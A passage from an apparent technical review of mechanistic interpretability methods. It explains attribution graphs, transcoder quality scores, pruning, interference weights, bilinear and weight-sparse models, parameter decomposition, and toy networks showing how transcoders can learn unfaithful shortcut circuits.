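Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word excite features for saying its first letter in the right position, and these excite features for saying "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect it acts mainly by changing where the model attends, which a graph with frozen attention patterns cannot show.

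### How much the substitutes capture

The corrected model always matches the original, so researchers have to measure a transcoder's quality in other ways. The most demanding is to run the replacement model without corrections. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced one MLP layer at a time and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. Ameisen and colleagues got their 50% agreement by replacing all the MLP layers at once with a 10-million-feature transcoder, the largest they trained for the 18-layer model.

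Their prompts were random passages from a public text dataset, with the filter for easy prompts described earlier. That filter also removed every prompt the model got wrong, so the 50% figure doesn't cover the model's mistakes, which investigators often want to explain.

A second measure is the reconstruction error, averaged over layers and normalised so that outputs of different sizes are comparable. The same 10-million-feature transcoder had an error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active per token. Its error was nearly twice as high even though it had three times as many features and more of them were active. A low average error also doesn't guarantee that the replacement model will give the same output as the original.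 For the 18-layer model, where the error was about 11.5%, the replacement model still produced a different token on half of the test prompts.

The other two measures describe a single attribution graph and depend on how much *influence* each node has. To calculate influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, then

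B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the influence of every node on every other node over paths of any length. The *completeness score* is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens and not from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output. The *replacement score* is stricter and measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced all the way back to the input tokens without starting at an error node.

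Suppose a token feeds one feature, which feeds a second, which feeds the output, and the two features and the output each get 20% of their input from error nodes. The completeness score is 0.8, because 80% of the input is explained at every step. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Longer paths therefore lower the replacement score even when every step is equally well explained.

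This helps to make sense of the scores that Ameisen and colleagues give for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone":

| Transcoder (10 million features) | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost the same, so the two kinds of transcoder explain about as much of each step. The difference in replacement scores is probably due mostly to path length. On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. Raising 0.80 to the power of 2.3 gives 0.60, and raising 0.78 to the power of 3.7 gives 0.40, both close to the reported replacement scores. This check is rough because it combines two prompts, but it suggests that the cross-layer transcoder does better here mainly because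 its paths have fewer steps where errors can enter. Those shorter paths are a real improvement only if the model's own computation is also that short.

These scores are for a single prompt. Across 260 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found that moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the graphs more than any other change to the method. Adding features also helped, but with diminishing returns.

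Neither score measures mechanistic faithfulness. A transcoder that reproduced every MLP output by the wrong steps would have no errors, so its graphs would score 1 on both. The scores also use absolute values, so two edges of +3 and −3 count as a lot of influence even though they cancel. Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to compare transcoders and to flag prompts that the method handles badly, but don't treat them as fundamental quantities.

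### Pruning the graph

An attribution graph can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for 80% of the total. They then do the same for the edges between the remaining nodes, with a threshold of 98%. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. They describe the thresholds as arbitrary, chosen by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read.

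To show what pruning costs, they recalculated the completeness score with the removed nodes counted as errors. The results for one prompt, which asks the model to complete another acronym, were:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it far more readable but lowers the score by 0.17. At the default setting, 30% of the weighted input to the nodes in this graph comes from errors or removed nodes.

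Ge and colleagues prune weak nodes during the backward pass, so earlier nodes get no credit for paths through them. The usual method calculates every node's contribution before removing the weak ones, so a node can survive because of a path through nodes that are no longer in the graph. On 20 prompts that test whether GPT-2 small can work out who received an object, their method recovered more of the output than the usual one for a given number of nodes. They also prove that the output's activation equals the sum of the contributions from all the nodes without inputs. This lets them calculate how much of the output a pruned graph accounts for without running the model again, although the result still describes the surrogate rather than the original model.

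The circuit diagrams in publications are usually smaller still. Researchers group features with similar roles into *supernodes*, such as three features that all respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. The grouping is manual because Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that worked in every case. They also leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a prompt as a maths problem, and they deliberately do not measure how much of the behaviour the final diagram explains. A completeness score reported for a graph therefore doesn't apply to the diagram drawn from it.

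### Skip transcoders

Later designs mostly try to fix a mismatch between how transcoders and MLP layers respond to small changes in their input. Each active feature in a transcoder responds to changes along one direction (its encoder vector) and produces output along one direction (its decoder vector), and the transcoder's response is the sum of these outputs. A transcoder with 100 active features can therefore respond to at most 100 independent directions of change. An ordinary MLP layer can respond to many more because it has thousands of neurons whose activations are not sparse.

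Paulo and colleagues proposed the *skip transcoder*, which adds a linear map from the layer's input straight to its output:

TC(x) = W_dec · z + W_skip · x + b

"Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability" reports that adding a linear skip map, W_skip, to a transcoder lowers reconstruction error with no loss of interpretability. The map removes the limit on how many directions the transcoder can use at once. Because it is linear and the same for every input, a trace can pass through it without freezing anything. In an attribution graph, it gives earlier features another route to later ones. But W_skip is always on and has no features of its own, so whatever the layer does through it appears only as stronger or weaker edges, with no node showing what was computed.

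*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides skip transcoders for every layer of Google's open Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The release also includes cross-layer transcoders, although according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team has given fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Other groups can train their own cross-layer transcoders with *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library that passes them to *circuit-tracer* to compute the graphs.

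### Mixtures of linear transforms

A more radical change is to stop using features as the units of computation. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues argue in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that transcoders break a computation into too many small pieces. For example, when a model does addition, transcoders learn a separate feature for each combination of digits, such as numbers ending in 6 and 9 giving a sum that ends in 5. Other work suggests that models represent numbers geometrically, which would let a few simple transformations do the same job. The transcoder's features, which act as a lookup table, may describe each case accurately but miss this structure.

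Their replacement for the MLP layer is

f(x) = Σ φ(e_t · x − b_t) · (U_t V_t x)

where each transform t has a gate, φ(e_t · x − b_t), that is zero on most inputs. When the gate is open, the transform applies a matrix U_t V_t to the whole input vector. A transcoder feature always writes in the same direction, whereas a transform's output direction depends on what it receives. The matrices have ranks between 32 and 512, so even a few active transforms can respond to many directions of change.

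On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest of these mixtures achieved a better trade-off between error and sparsity than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computing power. Counting active units somewhat favors the mixtures, because a transform of rank 512 does far more than a single feature. Comparing slopes is more relevant to tracing, and in the 18-layer model, the mixtures' matrix of slopes matched the original layer's substantially better than that of transcoders with the same number of active units. Larger transcoders reconstruct outputs better, but their slopes seemed to match the original layer's less well. If this holds up, choosing a transcoder by its reconstruction error could result in a worse surrogate for tracing.

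This improvement complicates tracing. A transform's output is a gate multiplied by a linear function of the same input, like the output of a Llama neuron. One feature's effect on another is therefore linear only if the gate is held constant, and the edge then omits any effect the source feature has on the gate. Transforms also have no fixed output direction to serve as a label. Lindsey and colleagues take their features from separately trained sparse autoencoders and mark each edge with the transforms that carried it. Some transforms perform a recognisable operation, but others seem redundant, such as a "France" transform that connects a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. Lindsey and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

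Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, independently developed a similar design called a mixture of decoders. They argue that substitutes made of sparse neurons, such as transcoders, significantly worsen a model's next-token predictions. Their transforms can have full rank, which is practical because tens of thousands of them share parameters. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that low rank pushes their own transforms towards narrower and more interpretable roles, but neither group has shown which design is better for tracing.

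Developers can avoid reconstruction errors altogether by building a language model from sparse, mostly linear parts. *Sparsely Gated Tiny Linear Experts* replaces the MLP layers with a large pool of linear neurons and a gating network that selects a few of them for each token, and in a small case study it interprets circuits in these layers without training a substitute. The gates still depend on the input, so a linear trace has to freeze them, but the connections it multiplies are the model's own. This approach requires training a new model, so researchers studying existing models still need a substitute and a way to check it.

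## Reading connections from the weights alone

An attribution graph covers one prompt, so it can't show whether the same features interact the same way on other prompts. Reading connections from the weights avoids this limitation because the weights are the same for every input. But many of the connections found this way never affect what the model does.

### Virtual weights between features

In the earlier example, a layer-3 feature with an activation of 2 had an edge of 1.0 to a layer-5 feature. Only the activation came from the prompt. The rest, 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, is the *virtual weight* between the two features. For a cross-layer transcoder it is

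V(s→t) = (Σ d_s^ℓ) · e_t

where the sum runs over the same layers as for an edge. Researchers can calculate this for any pair of features without running the model.

A virtual weight covers only the direct route through the residual stream at one token position. Routes through attention heads also depend on the attention patterns, and routes through other features depend on which of those features are active. A virtual weight of 0.5 means that whenever the source is active, it directly adds half its activation to the target's input, apart from normalisation. It doesn't show that the source is ever active when the addition would make a difference.

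### How unrelated features become connected

Suppose a network has three features but only two dimensions to carry them from one layer to the next. Each feature should pass through unchanged and have no effect on the other two. The network can spread the features evenly around a circle, with feature 1 at (1, 0), feature 2 at (−0.5, 0.87) and feature 3 at (−0.5, −0.87). If each feature is written and read along its own direction, the virtual weights are the dot products of these vectors:

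| | To feature 1 | To feature 2 | To feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| From feature 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| From feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The −0.5s in this table arise because two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, so no arrangement of three features makes all the unwanted weights zero. Someone who saw only the table might mistakenly conclude that the features inhibit each other.

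These weights cause little error if the network's features are rarely active together. When only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the later layer receives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns the negative values into zero, which gives the correct result. When features 1 and 2 are both active, each receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half the correct value. With five evenly spaced features, some of the unwanted weights are positive (0.31 between neighbours), and the network needs a negative bias to filter out their effect.

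Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study networks of this kind and call the unwanted connections *interference weights*. They define interference in two ways. The first definition treats each observed weight as the sum of an ideal weight and some interference. The second counts a weight as interference if removing it on its own doesn't raise the network's loss (its prediction error).

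Olah and colleagues first trained networks to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. In two copies trained from different random starting points, the real weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. A second design passed 128 features through 16 dimensions and had to compute a more complicated function. Its real and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights would not have separated them. Olah and colleagues present these results as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in them.

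Testing every weight individually is impractical for a large model, since 10 million features have about 10¹⁴ ordered pairs. Olah and colleagues therefore compared signs that a weight is real that take less computation to check, such as its size, its average effect and how often it has any effect. These worked better for finding the weights that matter most to the loss than for finding all the real ones.

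Discarding interference weights also removes real connections in the network. One hypothesis is that these connections help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably ignore interference weights but say they are not fully convinced. If researchers remove every weight that has no useful effect on ordinary text, the remaining weights describe the model's behaviour on that text but may not describe its behaviour under attack.

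### Interference in a trained language model

Large models show signs of the same problem. The researchers who developed cross-layer transcoders sampled 1,000 features from their 18-layer model and checked the connections against about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest positive virtual weights, a significant share connected features that were never active together in that text. This evidence is only suggestive, because the features might be active together in a larger sample.

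Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Their transformer has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features on its MLP layer and multiplied out the connections between tokens, positions, features and output logits. This gave about 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the model's parameter count. They then scored the weights in two ways.

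A weight's *effectiveness* is the size of its effect on the model's output probabilities, estimated as the KL divergence between the outputs with and without it. For a weight w from a source with activation s to the logit of a token with probability p, the score is

½ · w² · E[s² · p(1 − p)]

where E is the average over the training text. The factor p(1 − p) is tiny for a token that the model already considers very unlikely. With s = 1, a weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.02. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.00001 scores 0.000005, which is 4,000 times less, although the weight is twice as large.

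A weight's *helpfulness* is the average rise in the loss when it is removed. Harmful weights have negative helpfulness because the model predicts better without them. Helpfulness identifies interference more directly, but computing it for weights that don't lead straight to a logit takes a lot of compute, so Turner and colleagues measured only samples of those weights.

Turner and colleagues' clearest example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight can only hurt the model's predictions. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the best weights from "IN", because other routes through the model outweigh it. When the researchers ranked the weights by effectiveness instead of size, plausible capitalised endings came top,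 with "E" second.

Large weights are sometimes helpful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights led to Chinese punctuation and pieces of Chinese characters. But size alone doesn't show whether a weight is helpful or misleading. Effectiveness is a better but imperfect guide. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and they were at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight in the sample. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful ones.

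To see how many of the virtual weights the model needed, Turner and colleagues removed them, starting with the least effective. The model's loss on new text was 3.38 before pruning. Removing 70% of the virtual weights raised it by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. When they kept only 1%, roughly the number of parameters in the original model, its predictions became much worse.

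In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, although many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. About 2.4% of the weights accounted for 90% of the total benefit, but that is still some 8 million weights to interpret, nearly three times the model's parameter count. Turner and colleagues conclude that ranking these weights better wouldn't help much, and that a sparse description of the model would need different units.

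### Reweighting by co-activation

The simplest correction for large models is to give less weight to connections between features that are rarely active together. The developers of cross-layer transcoders call their version *target-weighted expected residual attribution* (TWERA):

TWERA(s→t) = V(s→t) · E[a_s · a_t] / E[a_t]

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and the target, and the averages run over a large body of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, with more weight on tokens where the target is more active. Suppose a target has three possible sources:

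| Source | Virtual weight | Average activation when the target is active | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which drives the target | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| B, never active in the same contexts | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| C, which switches the target off | −5 | 0 | 0 |

TWERA correctly removes B, which has a larger virtual weight than A but never influences the target. For a real feature that makes the 18-layer model output the name of a game, reordering the connections by TWERA removed many unrelated concepts and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee.

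Source C shows that filtering by co-activation misses connections that reliably suppress their targets, a limitation the developers acknowledge. Such a connection prevents the two features from being active together, so it gets the same score as a connection that does nothing. This matters for safety because a model's decision to answer a question can depend on other features suppressing its "can't answer" features. Attribution graphs have a related limitation, since they miss suppressed features on single prompts.

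Turner and colleagues partly avoid this problem by calculating what the target would have done without the connection. If C lowers the target's pre-activation from 2 to −3, removing it would switch the target on, so the connection gets credit for keeping the target off. This revealed how one feature in their model detects line breaks, which the largest positive weights alone would not have shown. Those weights came from token positions, but position information arriving through attention cancelled these inputs out. Attention also excited the feature about equally at line breaks and at other whitespace in computer code. Strong negative weights from the other whitespace tokens then kept it off everywhere except at line breaks.

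TWERA also gives high scores to some connections with extremely small virtual weights, because the features they connect are often active together. The ranking therefore depends as much on the text sample as on the network's weights. A reweighted score describes a connection's strength on that sample, not on all inputs, and a different sample could produce a different circuit.

### Restricting the features to one domain

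Another way to reduce interference is to look only at features involved in one kind of task. The developers of cross-layer transcoders did this to study addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99, kept the features active on at least ten prompts, and read the virtual weights between them. The prompts determined which features to include but did not change the weights.

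Most of the remaining connections made sense. Some features detect one of the numbers being added, or a property of it such as its last digit. These feed lookup features, which respond to combinations such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The lookup features feed sum features, such as one for answers ending in 5. A separate path estimates the size of the answer, and the two paths together determine the exact result.

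The intermediate lookup step follows from how MLP neurons and transcoder features work. Both add up one contribution from each number, then apply a threshold. The total for 1 + 4 plus the total for 2 + 3 therefore equals the total for 1 + 3 plus the total for 2 + 4. If the first two totals are both above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, so no neuron or feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers without also responding to some wrong sums.

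The researchers checked these connections by intervening on the prompt "36+59=". When they reversed the activations of the features for the final 6, the lookup features and the features for sums ending in 5 weakened, while the path for the approximate size remained mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95. Reversing the features for the final 9 instead produced 91. The tens digit stayed the same both times, as expected from two separate paths. The circuit doesn't clearly explain the new final digits.

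Addition is an unusually favourable case because researchers can test each feature on every possible problem and see exactly when it is active. When they had only examples from ordinary text, they thought a lookup feature for 6 and 9 was a general feature for sums ending in 5. Nobody can list all the inputs for a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, so choosing and labelling the features would be harder.

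### Checking the readings by running the model

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, tested how often weights alone reveal what a feature responds to. Their method, WeightLens, selects tokens and earlier features with unusually strong connections to a feature and uses them to list tokens that should activate it. It then runs the model on each token by itself and keeps only those that activate the feature.

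In GPT-2 small, 58.8% of transcoder features had at least one such description that passed the check, compared with 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. These descriptions were about as good as, or better than, those a language model wrote from text examples. Most of the other features probably depend on context, which a single token doesn't provide. Descriptions based on text examples were also poor for them, so the difficulty doesn't come only from using the weights.

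Reading connections from the weights partly worked for a feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B that responds to the word "all". Two of its strongest connections from earlier features also appeared in the attribution graph for "The team completed all", and one of those earlier features responds to "all" as well. But the tokens with the strongest direct connections to the layer-20 feature were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activate it. In the attribution graph, the layer-20 feature's largest single input was the token "all". The graph also counts routes through attention heads, which may explain the difference.

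The check can also reject real connections. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a feature for plotting code that has a strong connection from an earlier feature for words such as "plots". The connection looks sensible, but "plots" alone does not activate the later feature. Without running the model on longer text, they could not tell whether the connection was meaningful. WeightLens therefore works best for generating guesses, which then need to be tested by running the model.

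### Bilinear layers

These problems have led some researchers to build networks whose own weights are easier to analyse. One option is to change the MLP layer. Removing the SiLU from a Llama neuron's SiLU(g) · u leaves g · u, the product of two weighted sums of the input, and a layer made of such products is called *bilinear*. It is still nonlinear, but Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear Decomposition*, point out that its weights describe it completely. Each output can be written as

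xᵀAx

where x is the input and each entry of the matrix A gives the strength of the interaction between two inputs. Nothing needs freezing, and the formula holds for every x.

Because A can always be made symmetric, standard linear algebra splits it into separate directions whose effects add up. For example, if the output is the product of two inputs a and b, then

ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)²

so the layer has one direction that raises the output when the inputs agree and another that lowers it when they differ. In an image classifier with a single bilinear layer, the most important direction for each handwritten digit was easy to interpret, and Pearce and colleagues could construct adversarial examples from the weights.

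The exactness applies to a single layer, whose inputs and outputs are still hard to interpret in a language model. Pearce and colleagues therefore trained sparse dictionaries of features around the layer, which reintroduced reconstruction error. Attention also remains nonlinear. The largest language model they describe has six layers and was trained on children's stories. There they found a circuit that combines a sentiment feature with a negation feature (for words such as "not") and reverses the sentiment.

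### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models with the usual architecture to predict Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron had few connections, which left less room for superposition. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

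One circuit closes a string with the matching single or double quotation mark. A neuron detects a quotation mark, another detects its kind, and an attention head copies the kind to the end of the string. The circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections that its main components have with the rest of the model, so Gao and colleagues think someone could have found it without knowing the task. They are less hopeful about a circuit that counts nested brackets, whose components have many more connections.

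The bracket circuit estimates depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with one bracket when it needs two. This prediction held in the full sparse model and in ordinary models of similar ability. It is stronger evidence than the circuit's small size, because a prediction about new inputs could easily have failed.

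The connections in these circuits are the model's own weights, so they involve no reconstruction error. But choosing which connections belong to a circuit is still approximate. Gao and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation, which they acknowledge is an imperfect test of faithfulness. According to Turner and colleagues, a replication by Drori found that small, interpretable circuits from weight-sparse models can be unfaithful to the model's computation. Many units also still have more than one role.

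Scale is a larger obstacle. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits interpretable. They don't expect the method to produce competitive frontier models. To study an existing model, they trained a sparse one alongside it, with *bridges* that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the corresponding change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. This is promising, but a sparse model used this way is a surrogate, so its faithfulness still has to be tested.

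### Decomposing the parameters

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, work with an existing model and split its weights into simpler parts. Their method, developed mainly at the interpretability company Goodfire, writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each term in the sum is a *subcomponent* that reads along one direction (V_c) and writes along another (U_c). The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The remainder Δ contains whatever the subcomponents leave out.

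The remainder, Δ, makes the parts add up to the original weights for any choice of subcomponents, just as the error constants make a local replacement model match the original. The method therefore relies on ablation for evidence. A second neural network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is on each token. Training then removes the subcomponents it estimates to be unnecessary, wholly or partly, in combinations that an adversarial search selects to do the most damage to the output. Δ is always treated as unnecessary. If the output stays close to the original, the subcomponents left in place are probably the ones that produce it.

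This test is stricter than removing everything outside a circuit at once, because removing only one of two parts can reveal errors that cancel when both are removed. It is still approximate, because no search can try every combination and a trained network estimates what is necessary. The largest model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has four layers and 67 million parameters. The method covers both attention and MLP layers, and they used the subcomponents to edit how the model predicts emoticons.

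Decomposing the parameters doesn't remove interference. Subcomponents in different layers still interact through the same residual stream, and Turner and colleagues expect the virtual weights between them to have similar problems. Researchers would still need to work out which of those connections matter.

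## Tests on networks whose mechanism is known

Nobody knows the correct circuit for a behaviour in a large language model, so researchers can't check a trace against it. Perturbation tests are only a partial substitute, because a disagreement between the surrogate and the model doesn't show which step is wrong. Researchers can compare the surrogate with the real mechanism step by step in a small network whose weights they set by hand, or whose function they can write down exactly. This is the only direct test of mechanistic faithfulness. It can show that a failure is possible and what causes it, but not how often it happens in large models.

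### A transcoder that memorises

The toy network in Olah's note on mechanistic faithfulness takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It needs two ReLU neurons per number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

If xᵢ is 0.7, the first neuron outputs 0.7 and the second outputs 0. If xᵢ is −0.7, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.7. Each number in the training data is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. When Olah trained a transcoder on this data, it learned almost exactly these two features for each number.

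He then made one change to the data. In about 5% of the training examples, the input was always the same point, p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …]. The network treats p like any other input, but the transcoder learned a special feature for it:

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

If λ is 1 and b is 2, the feature adds up the first three numbers, subtracts 2, and writes the result to the first three outputs. At p the sum is 3, so the feature correctly writes 1 to each. On most other inputs the sum is below 2 and the feature is off. The transcoder's ordinary features for the first three numbers also shifted so that they no longer responded to p. Olah calls the new feature a *datapoint feature*.

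The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. The transcoder needs three active features at p without the datapoint feature, one for each nonzero number, but only one with it. If p makes up 5% of the data, this saves an average of 0.1 active features per example. The saving would be negligible if p were rare, and it would not reduce the loss without a penalty on active features. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that their product determined whether a datapoint feature formed.

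The transcoder's output at p is correct, so measures based on reconstruction error would not reveal the problem. Lowering the first number from 1 to 0.9 reveals it, because the network's first three outputs become 0.9, 1 and 1, while the datapoint feature gives 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. An attribution graph for p would therefore show the first number driving the second and third outputs, although the network has no such connections.

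Text datasets also contain repeated passages, such as software licences. A language model may memorise some of these, in which case a transcoder should have features for them. But a datapoint feature looks the same whether the model memorised the passage or only the transcoder did. Olah thinks he and others underestimated this risk when they moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. A sparse autoencoder describes only what a layer's activations contain, so poorly chosen features make the activations harder to understand, whereas in a transcoder they amount to a false claim about how the model computes those activations.

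### Matching the slopes

Olah's proposed remedy compares the transcoder's Jacobian, its matrix of slopes, with that of the original layer. For the first three numbers at p, the network's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. The datapoint feature's Jacobian has a one in all nine places. *Jacobian matching* adds a penalty for the difference to the training objective:

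‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between entries, which is 6 in this example because the six off-diagonal entries are each wrong by 1.

Calculating every entry would take far too much computation for a large layer, so Olah multiplies both matrices by a random vector v and compares the results. Software can do these multiplications without building either matrix. If each entry of v is randomly 1 or −1, the squared difference here is 12 when all three signs agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and 4 otherwise, so the average is again 6.

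In the toy network, this penalty removed the datapoint feature, but the ordinary features for the first three numbers remained slightly inaccurate. Olah describes the note as very preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in its claims.

A transcoder could also satisfy the penalty without learning the right mechanism. For example, at x₁ = 1 the feature ReLU(10x₁ − 9.9) has an activation of only 0.1 but a slope of 10. Training could use many features like this to adjust the slopes while adding little to a sparsity penalty that sums activations. Penalties that come closer to counting active features, such as the tanh penalty described earlier, reduce the problem. Olah suggests also penalising the size of each feature's contribution to the Jacobian, which would be large here.

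Even a perfect match to the layer's Jacobian may not be desirable. Suppose a layer represents one concept using ten neurons, each of which also helps to represent other concepts. When the concept is present, all ten neurons are on, and the layer responds to changes in ten directions. Olah expects one strong response from the concept and nine weak ones from the neurons' other roles. An exact match would force the transcoder to reproduce the weak responses, which he regards as a side effect of superposition. But the network really does produce them, so a surrogate that leaves them out will mispredict the effects of some small perturbations. The same trade-off arose with interference weights.

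### Slopes of transcoders for language models

Researchers can also compare Jacobians in real language models, because calculating a layer's slopes doesn't require understanding the layer. Lindsey and colleagues did this when they compared transcoders with mixtures of linear transforms. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked at which transcoder features make the transcoder's Jacobian agree with the original layer's. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the two Jacobians had a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 would mean they were identical apart from scale.

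Nearly all of this similarity came from what they call *neuron features*, transcoder features whose encoder and decoder vectors closely match the incoming and outgoing weights of a single MLP neuron. Neuron features alone scored about 0.3, the same as the whole transcoder, while the other features alone scored about 0.05.

The 0.3 is hard to judge by itself. This transcoder has around 50 active features per token and the layer has 10,240 neurons, so the transcoder can't reproduce all the layer's slopes, and by Olah's argument it shouldn't. The 0.05 is more worrying. About two thirds of the way through this model, roughly a third of all feature activations come from features that are not neuron features. These appear in attribution graphs like any other features, but the slopes behind their edges have almost no counterpart in the original layer.

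Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting points. Each transcoder had a million features, but only about 22,000 in one had a close match in the other, and nearly half of those were neuron features. A feature that appears or disappears depending on the starting point is unlikely to be a distinct part of the model. These experiments used per-layer transcoders, and the comparison of slopes covers only very small changes.

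### A two-step circuit that became one step

A cross-layer transcoder can fail in another way, because its features can write past a layer that does real work. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, demonstrates this in a small network that computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The researchers set the weights by hand. The first layer has four neurons:

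e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The neuron e is 1 if a is true and b is false, and f is 1 if b is true and a is false. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The sum e + f + g + h is therefore 2 when both XORs are true, and i is above zero only in that case. Each of these values has its own direction in the residual stream, so superposition does not affect what follows.

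The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs, and trained per-layer transcoders for comparison. Both reproduced the network's outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoder for the second layer read only e, f, g and h, and was active only when the whole expression was true, like neuron i. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the cross-layer transcoder had no active features in the second layer.

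The transcoder's first layer had become a lookup table. Four features each detected one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. Another four detected a false XOR and set the corresponding intermediate values to zero. A trace of this transcoder would connect the inputs directly to the final answer and omit the step from the two XORs to the AND.

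A simplified version of the shortcut shows how one could detect the mistake. The feature ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 when a and c are true and b and d are false, and 0 for the other 15 inputs. Adding three similar features, one for each of the other inputs whose answer is true, gives the right final answer for all 16 inputs in one step. The table compares this shortcut with the real network.

| Test | Real network | One-step shortcut |
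|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same input, with e set to 0 before the second layer | 0 | 1 |
| a = 2, b = −1, c = 1, d = 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, the real network no longer gives 1 because its second layer depends on e. The shortcut still gives 1 because it reads the inputs directly. The third row uses an input outside the training data, and the two disagree again.

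A lookup table is unusually easy to learn in this toy setting, because the transcoder had 32 features in its first layer and only 16 inputs to cover. The researchers acknowledge that lookup tables may be impractical for the far larger range of inputs a language model receives, which could force a transcoder to keep the intermediate steps.

### Why extra decoders are cheap

The study argues that the training objective rewards such shortcuts. When a feature already active in an early layer also writes to later layers, it adds decoder vectors but no active features. A sparsity limit that counts only active features therefore does not restrict the extra decoder vectors.

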